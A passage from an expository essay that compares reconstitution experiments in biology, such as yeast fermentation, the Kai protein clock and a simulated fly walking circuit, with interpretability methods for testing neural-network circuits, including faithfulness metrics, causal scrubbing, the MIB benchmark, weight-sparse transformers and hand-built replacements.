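It is debatable whether this missing activity is part of the fermentation mechanism or a background condition. An ATPase does not turn sugar into anything, so the list of steps from glucose to alcohol can leave it out. But the rate of those steps depends on how fast something uses up ATP, and whatever uses it depends on those steps to supply it. This two-way dependence makes the activity look more like part of the mechanism's organisation than a background condition. Bechtel sees the discoveries of the 1930s as a partial vindication of the biologists, because the enzymes' reactions explained fermentation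 only once researchers understood how the cell organises them. Pasteur was wrong that fermentation needs a living cell, but the cell's other activities help to keep it going.

### A clock made of three proteins

Cyanobacteria are photosynthetic bacteria, and many of their activities follow a daily rhythm even in constant light. Around 2000, the standard explanation of such internal clocks was a feedback loop in gene expression. A cell makes a protein from a clock gene, the protein builds up and switches off that gene, and the cycle restarts once the protein has broken down. Cyanobacteria seemed to fit this pattern. Their three clock genes encode the proteins KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, and excess KaiC switches off its own gene.

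KaiC also gains and loses phosphate groups over a day. Early in 2005, Tomita and colleagues reported that this rhythm continued in cells kept in the dark, which make almost no new RNA or protein. The rhythm apparently did not depend on the gene loop. But a cell in the dark still contains thousands of kinds of molecule, and the experiment did not show which of them produced the rhythm.

Nakajima and colleagues (2005), in *Reconstitution of Circadian Oscillation of Cyanobacterial KaiC Phosphorylation in Vitro*, purified the three Kai proteins, mixed them with ATP in a test tube at 30°C, and took samples over about three days. The proportion of KaiC carrying phosphate rose and fell with a period of about 24 hours. The tube contained no genes or machinery for making proteins, so a loop of gene expression could not have caused the rhythm. This overturned the belief that a daily clock has to run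 on such a loop.

Two further results suggest that the rhythm is more than an artifact of the test tube. Its period stayed nearly the same when the temperature changed, as a living clock's does, although most chemical reactions speed up considerably with warmth. Nakajima and colleagues also tested mutant versions of KaiC from strains with unusually short or long daily cycles, and the periods in the tube were consistent with those in the living strains. If the tube and the cell kept time in different ways, there would be little reason to expect the mutations to affect both alike.

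In outline, KaiA makes KaiC attach phosphate groups to itself. Once KaiC carries enough of them, it binds KaiB, and the pair capture KaiA. Without free KaiA, KaiC loses its phosphate, the proteins separate, and the cycle begins again. Researchers worked out much of this detail later. In 2005 they knew that the three proteins were enough to make a rhythm but only partly understood how. A rebuild can therefore confirm a list of parts before anyone can explain well what the parts do.

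The result does not show that the clocks of flies or people work without gene feedback. Even in cyanobacteria, where the three proteins can produce a rhythm without the gene loop, growing cells need the loop to keep that rhythm reliable. Teng and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Circadian Oscillations in Growing Cyanobacteria Require Transcriptional Feedback*, found that growing cells without the loop drift out of step with one another.

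The 2005 clock also lacked the other proteins that, in the cell, use the Kai proteins' signal to switch genes on and off. Chavan and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstitution of an Intact Clock Reveals Mechanisms of Circadian Timekeeping*, added two proteins that carry the clock's signal (SasA and CikA), the protein that acts on genes (RpaA), and a piece of DNA for it to bind. They attached fluorescent labels so they could watch the components continuously instead of removing samples. The whole system, including the binding of RpaA to the DNA, kept a common rhythm for many days.

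The larger rebuild also showed that SasA affects the clock. Biologists had mainly thought of it as an output, which responds to the clock without changing it. Chavan and colleagues found that SasA helps KaiB bind KaiC, which changes the clock's period and strengthens its rhythm, especially when KaiB is scarce. Nakajima and colleagues had supplied the three proteins in amounts that worked, so their rebuild gave no sign that SasA made any difference. Those three proteins can produce the rhythm, but SasA helps keep it going when conditions vary. The list of three was therefore incomplete, much as the list of fermentation enzymes had been.

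### When feedback is too hard to follow

A person can trace a chain of reactions by starting at one end, but loops are much harder to trace. Bechtel argues in *Biological Mechanisms* that people tend to picture mechanisms as linear pathways, while living systems rely heavily on feedback and cycles. He uses the history of feedback to show how difficult it is. Ktesibios used it in a water clock in about 270 BCE, but later engineers kept having to rediscover it, and it became a recognised design principle only after James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788. In the twentieth century, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to use feedback to aim anti-aircraft guns, and found that the system swung back and forth out of control if it responded too quickly to a noisy signal.

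A small calculation shows why a diagram is not enough. Suppose an attendant corrects the water level in a tank once an hour, but has to work from the previous hour's reading. Let *d* be the distance from the line in centimetres, and let the attendant remove *k* times the old reading:

*d*(next hour) = *d*(now) − *k* × *d*(an hour ago)

Suppose the level has been 8 cm too high for two readings in a row. If *k* is 0.5, the next errors are 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 and 0 cm, and the error dies away. If *k* is 1, they are 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and 8, and the level keeps cycling every six hours. If *k* is 1.5, they are −4, −16, −10, 14 and 29, and the swings grow. The diagram has the same parts and arrows in all three cases, but whether the level settles depends on the value of *k*, which the diagram leaves out. Someone reasoning from the diagram alone would find that a high level leads to a correction, and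 might reasonably expect the tank to settle.

For this reason Bechtel and Abrahamsen turn to computational models. In what they call *dynamic mechanistic explanation*, researchers first find the parts and operations by experiment, then write an equation for how each quantity changes, and run the equations to see how the whole system behaves. One of their examples is Albert Goldbeter's 1995 model of the fruit fly's clock. Experiments had suggested that a protein called PER shuts off its own gene, but it wasn't obvious that such a loop would keep oscillating instead of settling at a constant level. Goldbeter wrote equations for the gene's RNA and several forms of the protein. With plausible reaction rates, they produced a sustained rhythm of about 24 hours.

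The model showed that the proposed loop could produce a daily rhythm, but not that flies keep time that way. A similar model of gene feedback in cyanobacteria, written before 2005, might well have produced a convincing rhythm too, even though the Kai proteins turned out not to need that feedback to keep time.

### A walking circuit in a simulated fly

Researchers can now simulate far larger systems because they have mapped nearly all the neurons and connections in the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. In 2025 Pugliese and colleagues used such a map, called a *connectome*, to simulate how a fly's nerve cord produces the rhythm of walking. In their model of 4,604 neurons, stimulating one that carries commands from the brain makes the motor neurons oscillate. The motor neurons still oscillated after they removed all but 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, the 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons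 connecting them.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested this circuit more thoroughly. They scored rhythm from 0 to 1, and a circuit passed at 0.5 or above. Because nobody has measured all the model's parameters, they ran each circuit with 32 random sets of values not used in the search for circuits. The 148 neurons passed every time, scoring on average 0.017 lower than the full model. With any one of the three interneurons removed, the circuit failed all 32 times, and the average loss was 0.912. Replacing an interneuron with its partner of the same type on the other side of the body was just as damaging.

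Whether all three interneurons are essential depends on how much error is acceptable. A fourth interneuron can partly replace one of them, giving a circuit with an average loss of 0.078, which is acceptable if the limit is 0.10 but too high if it is 0.05. The original circuit's loss reached 0.332 for one set of parameters, and adding the fourth interneuron to the original three reduced that worst case to 0.004. A neuron can therefore be unnecessary for passing the test and still make the behaviour more reliable, as SasA does for the Kai clock.

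The required neurons also change with the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues required a certain number of motor neurons to oscillate, rather than a high average score, their search kept 4 interneurons, compared with 10 for the original task. The two sets had 3 neurons in common. Both left out one of the three interneurons that had been essential to the 148-neuron circuit, so even in the simulation, whether a neuron was necessary depended on which other neurons remained.

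The most useful check is to simulate only the stimulated neurons and the motor neurons, which the search protects from removal because losing them could remove the task itself. In the walking model, these 145 neurons failed every time on their own, so the three interneurons were contributing. But in a different nerve-cord model with 2,488 neurons, the 72 protected ones reproduced about 95% of the response by themselves. A search could remove all the others and appear to have found a very small circuit, when the protected neurons had been enough from the start.

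Mahdavi and colleagues warn that sufficiency in their model "is not biological necessity", and that a circuit that works in the simulator is no evidence that a fly needs it. A living fly may walk using neurons the simulation can do without or chemistry it omits. They also call their walking test circular, because Pugliese and colleagues found the circuit using the same simulator and the same measure of success. Finding it again confirms that the search works, but independent evidence would require silencing those interneurons in real flies and observing how they walk.

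### Purified, substitute and simulated parts

Purified parts, like the resistor in a copied radio, work whether or not the builder understands them. The rhythm in the tube is therefore good evidence that the real Kai proteins are enough to produce it under those conditions, but weaker evidence for any particular description of what each one does. Reconstitution can also mislead, mainly when preparing the parts damages the system. Fermentation in yeast juice slowed because extraction had removed an activity that living yeast has, and researchers drew the wrong conclusion about hexosediphosphate for decades.

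Substitute parts are better for testing a claim about an operation, though they don't identify the part that normally performs it. Meyerhof's potato enzyme was foreign to yeast, and it contributed ATP-splitting to the juice. When it kept fermentation going, this was fairly specific evidence that ATP-splitting was the operation in short supply. Adding crude yeast extract would have been less convincing, since the extract might have helped in many other ways. But the potato enzyme could not show how living yeast uses up its ATP, because any process that did so at the right rate would have had a similar effect.

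A simulation tests the description itself, because undiscovered properties of the parts can't contribute to the result. Researchers can also easily change one connection at a time, or try hundreds of different circuits, as Mahdavi and colleagues did. But the real parts may behave differently from the simulated ones. The case for the Kai clock is stronger than the case for the walking circuit because the rhythm appeared in real proteins, and because mutations changed it in the test tube much as they did in living cells.

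Artificial neural networks avoid some of this trade-off, because a copy of a network contains the real parts, undamaged and with every number known.

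## Running a proposed circuit with the rest of the network switched off

Nakajima and colleagues had to purify three proteins and mix them in a tube to find out whether they could keep time on their own. Someone with a copy of a neural network can test a proposed circuit without physically isolating it. They give the network an input, let the circuit's components compute as usual, and overwrite the output of everything else. If the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, the behaviour should still appear.

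Running a proposed circuit on its own is the most common kind of rebuild in interpretability. The main difficulty is that every component outside the circuit still has to output some number, and the researcher has to choose which.

### What fills the gap

Call the whole network M and the circuit C, and let F be a score for the behaviour, such as the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. F(M) is the intact network's score, and F(C) is the score when only the circuit computes normally. The simplest measure of faithfulness is the ratio of the two:

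faithfulness = F(C) ÷ F(M)

Suppose a network has a logit difference of 4.0 on some input. Head A contributes 2.5, head B contributes 1.0, and the other 0.5 is a constant that doesn't depend on the input. If the proposed circuit is head A alone, a researcher can test it by setting B's contribution to zero. The logit difference is then 2.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 3.0/4.0 = 75%. But if B contributes 0.8 on average over many inputs, and the researcher uses that average instead of zero, the logit difference is 3.8 and the faithfulness is 95%. With a pass mark of 90%, the circuit fails the first test and passes the second.

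Setting B to zero shows how the network performs without B, while setting B to its average removes only the extra 0.2 that B adds for this particular input. The second test in effect treats B's usual 0.8 as a background condition, like the water pressure in the cistern's supply pipe. A third option is to use B's output from a different input. If that output were −0.6, the score would be 2.4, or 60%.

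The simple ratio also gives a circuit credit for things it didn't do. With both heads set to zero, the constant still leaves a score of 0.5, so a circuit with nothing in it would get 12.5%. Averages make this worse. If A's average output is 0.7, an empty circuit scores 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.0, which is half the full score. Many researchers therefore subtract F(∅), the score with everything ablated:

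faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) ÷ (F(M) − F(∅))

In the example, this gives 71% when the outputs of the switched-off parts are replaced with zeros and 90% when they are replaced with averages. The subtraction serves the same purpose as simulating only the protected neurons in the fly's nerve cord.

Either version can exceed 100%, because a circuit outperforms the full network when the components left out were, on balance, pushing it away from the right answer. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) had a normalised faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, which means it was very good at the task but reproduced the network's behaviour poorly.

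### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is the actual reconstitution criterion, because testing it means running the proposed circuit without the rest of the network and checking whether the phenomenon still occurs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues added two more criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the network uses.

Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer, and scores 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only the first route then has a faithfulness of 100%, although the network uses both. The omission shows up only when someone removes the first route from both the circuit and the full network. The circuit then scores 0, while the network still scores 4 by using the second route.

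*Completeness* generalises this. For every set of components K inside the circuit, the circuit without K should behave much like the network without K:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in C

(The symbol ∖ means "without".) *Minimality* checks for the opposite fault, which is padding. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K

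The set K is included to account for backups. In a circuit with both routes, removing a component from the first changes nothing while the second is running, but lowers the score from 4 to 0 once the second is gone.

Both criteria work by removing parts, so they are closer to physiologists' inhibitory experiments than to a rebuild. They check whether the list of parts matches what the network uses, once a faithfulness test has shown that the list is enough.

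Completeness is expensive to check in full. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers sample them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work in warning that too small a sample is unreliable, and measures what the network can do with the whole circuit removed instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts this on the same scale as faithfulness:

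completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) ÷ (F(M) − F(∅))

Here the ideal value is 0, since removing a complete circuit should leave none of the behavior. This is Wang and colleagues' test with K set to the entire circuit. It takes much less computation, but it can miss a mismatch that appears only when part of the circuit is removed.

The two normalised scores are most useful together. If a network only adds up its components' contributions, faithfulness and this version of completeness must sum to 1. In the example with heads A and B, using zeros, they are 71% and 29%, so the second can be calculated from the first. If the circuit contains only one of two routes, both scores are 1 when the routes are redundant and 0 when the network needs both at once. A sum far from 1 is therefore a sign that components inside the circuit interact with components outside it.

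### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known test of this kind is several years old and used a small model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues studied how it continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

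The proposed account has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others read from the second "John" and reduce the attention that the last group of heads, the *name movers*, gives to that name. The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar but carried no information about which name was repeated. The circuit's score was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour.

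The 87% is good evidence that these 26 heads do most of what attention heads contribute to the task. It doesn't show that the heads are enough by themselves, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The MLPs process the heads' output, so they look more like parts that the account leaves out than like a background condition.

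The search for the circuit also revealed redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit. They also found *negative name movers*, which make the right answer less likely. A simpler circuit without either group was about as faithful as the full one, but it matched the model noticeably less well when they removed random sets of heads, or whole groups of heads, from both.

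The full circuit passed those milder completeness tests but failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the set of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. The worst gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is almost no use for predicting how the model will behave when those heads are removed. (The match with the earlier figure of 87% is a coincidence.) The sets that made the circuit fail mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

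In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original for some choice of K, which is a weak requirement. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect.

### Causal scrubbing

Running the network's own attention heads with everything else switched off tests whether the proposed circuit includes the right heads. It hardly tests whether the descriptions of what each head does are correct, because a head labelled "name mover" works the same whatever its label.

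Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, describes a way to test the labels as well. An account implies which values should be interchangeable. If a head's output represents only "the subject is plural", the head's output on any other sentence with a plural subject should work equally well. The method makes all the swaps that the account permits at once and checks whether the behaviour persists.

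Take the invented circuit for "The keys to the cabinet", in which an MLP reads a plural mark that an earlier head wrote. A researcher would test it like this:

1. Pick a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and note that the right answer is "are".
2. Start at the output. The account says that only the MLP matters here, so take everything else that feeds the output from a random sentence, perhaps "The bird on the roof".
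3. Go back to the MLP. The account says that it needs only the head's mark, so take everything else it reads from another random sentence.
4. Go back to the head. The account says that its output means only "plural subject", so take that output from a different sentence with a plural subject, such as "The letters from the lawyer".
5. Finish the calculation with these borrowed values and record the score. Repeat with many starting sentences, and compare the average with the intact network's.

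Ordinary ablation stops after steps 2 and 3. Step 4 tests the label, because the score will drop if the head actually records *which* word is the subject and the MLP treats "letters" differently from "keys".

Redwood Research also argues that the borrowed values should come from real inputs rather than be zeros or averages. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would run equally well without it. Values from random inputs keep the component's usual range and variation but break any link with the right answer.

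Their first results were mixed. They had already worked out how a small transformer judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. In their account, two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and a third checks that the brackets are nested correctly. When the account specified only the first check in detail, the scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% when only the second was specified and 72% when both were. (On this scale, 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled.) A more specific account permits more swaps, so it can be wrong in more ways.

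The other test concerned *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The standard account of how they do this recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. Letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and allowing information through several more pathways, raised this to 86%. The failed reconstitution had pointed to influences that the standard account missed, as Bechtel and Richardson would expect.

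A good score doesn't prove that an account is correct. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. An account can also score too well because it omits components that work against the behaviour, like the negative name movers.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method at Redwood Research, later wrote that it had mainly produced negative results, which persuaded the team to give up interpretability research. He still thought it the most reasonable measure available. He suspected that few people had adopted it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the published account of modular addition had held up well under a similar test. That network is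 tiny and does exact arithmetic, so the result may offer little reassurance about other networks.

### How much the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
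- whether to overwrite whole components or single connections between them
- what value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They then re-tested the indirect-object circuit with some of these choices changed.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
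|---|---|
| Overwrite connections outside the circuit, not whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence, not an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Overwrite heads outside the circuit's listed token positions only → treat all positions alike | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

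The first row is awkward for the original account. Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of particular connections but tested it by whole heads, which lets each head use connections outside that circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this a weaker test that can make a circuit look better than it is. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections themselves at the listed token positions, the median score was well over 100%, although a stricter test might be expected to lower it. The circuit therefore outperformed the full network by a wide margin, which makes it a worse match than the 87% score had indicated.

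The last row depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose the network scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit appears to recover 100% of the network's score. Sentence by sentence, it recovers 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Comparing average scores can therefore hide the fact that a circuit scores too high on some inputs and too low on others. In the real data, some sentences gave figures in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the network's own score is close to zero.

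The circuit also did better on sentences where the giver's name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on those where it comes second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference for circuits that an algorithm found in GPT-2. A circuit with 5% of the connections, found using sentences where the giver's name comes second, scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences where the name comes first.

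To see whether any of these methods was right, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that engineers had compiled from a known program instead of training. One of them outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position. Overwriting this connection with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Overwriting it with zeros removes the positions and breaks the calculation. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another input, even though the network's workings are fully known. Three discovery algorithms that had seemed to make mistakes on these networks recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were defined with the same kind of ablation the algorithms used.

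Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." The scores are still meaningful, but the choice of ablation determines what information the circuit is given and what it must work out itself. In the indirect-object test, replacing the rest of the network's activations with averages over sentences with the same template supplies the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the name. If those activations were set to zero, the circuit would have to supply the grammar and the expectation of a name as well. A faithfulness score reported without its ablation method is therefore incomplete, as a report that yeast juice fermented would be if it didn't mention what was in the flask.

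### A shared benchmark

If every study makes its own choices, nobody can tell whether a new method of finding circuits is better than an old one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed these choices in advance. It covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Each test input is paired with another that usually has a different answer, and ablated components take their values from that second input.

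The benchmark scores methods rather than single circuits. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot each circuit's normalised faithfulness against its size. One summary score is the area under this curve, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, which penalises circuits that do better than the network as well as those that do worse. On this second score 0 is perfect, and random circuits got around 0.7.

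The best method overall estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. It scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 0.01 on the same task in Llama-3.1, and 0.00 on arithmetic, where lower scores are better. No method scored below 0.18 on the harder science questions.

These scores are less impressive if the goal is a small circuit, because the area covers sizes from 0 to 100% of the network and the smallest circuits take up very little of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections, and everything with 5% or more, would also score about 0.03. The low scores show that these methods can safely discard most of a network, but they are weaker evidence that what remains is small enough for a person to understand.

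Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit and scored how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. The best method scored 0.81. Ablating the connections one at a time and measuring the exact effect of each scored only 0.28, although the same procedure had the best score for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the low score. They also point out that the effects of single removals don't reliably predict the effect of removing many connections at once, which is what happens when everything outside a circuit is ablated.

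The benchmark is still open to new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the entries that improved on it did so mainly by combining several methods or filtering out components whose importance varied too much.

Newer evidence suggests that faithfulness may not be a reliable way to rank circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods on networks with known circuits, 30 times per task, and compared pairs of same-size circuits found by the same method. The worse circuit sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, so choosing by faithfulness would have discarded a better circuit that the method had already found. Changing the ablation on the same circuits changed how often this happened and how much worse the chosen circuit was.

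Several groups have responded by asking for more than one measure. *MechRL* (2026) compares each circuit with a random one of the same size, removes the circuit to see whether the behaviour collapses, and checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had found by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software package with six kinds of check, including whether the search finds the same circuit again on resampled data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers error estimates that stay valid however long the search goes on, which matters because researchers often try many circuits and stop when one looks good.

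### Networks trained to have small circuits

All these tests use the network as it is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether a string opened with a double quotation mark should close with a double or a single one. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss down to 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages over the training data. This is a stricter test than averaging over sentences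 with the same template, because averages over all the training data supply much less of the task's context. The circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, with each node as small as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating their circuits and leaving the rest of the network intact, and the network did much worse at the tasks.

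Their best evidence comes from a different circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A faithfulness score could not have shown this, because it only compares the circuit with the network on inputs someone has already chosen.

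One reason for caution is that Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's final logits after pruning to improve its predictions, and they say they are unsure whether this is principled. Their circuits also do not fully pass causal scrubbing. The circuits performed much worse when the pruned parts were filled with values from random inputs instead of averages, and swapping values that should have meant the same thing worked only for some tasks. The models themselves need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

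*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in a sparse network can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons each, the circuits had an average faithfulness of 1.01, and 14 of the 16 scored at least 0.95. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less for 11 of the prompts, but not for the other five. So for some words, a small circuit reproduced the prediction almost perfectly, but the network could still make much of the same prediction without it.

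## Replacing a network with hand-written weights, formulas or substitute parts

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a component by swapping values between inputs. A more direct test is to replace the component with one built from the explanation. Researchers have built such replacements from hand-written weights, from formulas, and from new components trained to imitate the originals. A replacement may also contain values copied from the original network or fitted to it, so a match in behaviour supports the explanation only to the extent that the match doesn't depend on those values.

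### Hand-written curve detectors

The best-known hand-built circuit imitates part of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in one of the network's early layers that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

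The account of how the network detects curves is fairly simple. The earliest neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these to detect rough lines, then lines and simple curves, and finally full curves. A neuron that detects an arch has positive weights to horizontal lines at the top and to sloping lines on either side, so it responds most when there are lines along the whole arch. The neurons in a family do the same thing at different angles, so someone who understands one can rotate it to get the others.

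In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to build a curve-detecting network of about 50,000 parameters, setting the weights by hand instead of training them. Olah and colleagues call this a "cleanroom reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program from a description without copying its code. The hand-made neurons responded much like the trained ones to artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colours and textures.

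Very little of this match seems to be borrowed from InceptionV1. The builders copied the order of its layers, but that order is part of the account they were testing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the weights as hand-tuned and generated by a program. If the builders had kept adjusting the weights until the responses matched, that would be a kind of borrowing, but it is hard to see how a person could get 50,000 weights right that way without a good idea of what the weights should do.

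Rabiza goes a little too far in concluding from the resemblance that the decomposition accurately reflects how the trained circuit is organised. Olah and colleagues say that the trained detectors also have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and the hand-made version could match the trained one on simple curves without those weights. Photographs are a harder test than drawings. A researcher can also remove the trained neurons from InceptionV1, put the hand-made ones in their place, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns, on the same scale as normalised faithfulness.

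A rebuild also can't reveal parts that nobody thought to compare it with. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many rarely active features, and found more curve detectors in the same network, which filled gaps between the orientations of the known neurons. Cammarata and colleagues had matched the neurons on their list quite well, but it was incomplete.

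Writing weights without training has recently become much easier. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to write small control networks from scratch, without being able to test them. These networks beat networks trained for 100,000 steps on four of five tasks. Claude also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a small board and won at least 85% of its games against each of three rather weak trained opponents.

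These networks are good evidence that a method written into the weights is enough for the task, but they don't show how a trained network does it. Kundu found that every control network Claude wrote or repaired used a known textbook method. In one repair, a single edit raised a network's success rate at getting a simulated car up a hill from 0% to 100%. A repair like that doesn't require a correct account of what the faulty network was doing, because a textbook controller would work anyway. The curve detectors are better evidence about a trained network because their builders compared them with its neurons, as well as checking that they could detect curves.

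### A formula for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced a network's calculation with a formula. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so the total wraps round to 0 after 112. They trained it on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but it learned to add the rest almost perfectly.

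According to their account, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(210° + 240°) = cos 210° × cos 240° − sin 210° × sin 240° = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

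sin(210° + 240°) = sin 210° × cos 240° + cos 210° × sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

An angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 points to three o'clock, which is the correct answer to 7 + 8 on a clock.

The network then has to turn this angle into a score for every possible answer *c*. It uses the cosine of the difference between the two angles, which a third identity gives:

cos(sum − *c*) = cos(sum) × cos(*c*) + sin(sum) × sin(*c*)

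The right answer, three o'clock, scores 1, only slightly more than two and four o'clock, which score 0.87. Nine o'clock scores −1. Adding the scores from another hand that turns five times as fast widens the gap. On that hand, an answer one hour out is 150° out and scores −0.87. The combined score is 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the best wrong answers, which are two hours out. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such speeds, or frequencies.

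They tested the account by replacing more and more of the calculation. The loss in the table measures how far the network is from giving the right answer a probability of 1. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998.

| What the replacement does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original network) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replaces 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
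| Keeps only the parts of the neurons' formulas that depend on the sum | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replaces all the logits with a five-term formula | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |

The formula in the last row adds up one cosine for each frequency, each multiplied by a coefficient:

logit for *c* = α₁ cos(*w*₁(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + … + α₅ cos(*w*₅(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle that one unit spans at a given frequency. Nanda and colleagues chose the five coefficients to fit the network's logits, so both the frequencies and the coefficients come from the network. These are only ten numbers, and the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the about 1.4 million logits that the network produces across all inputs.

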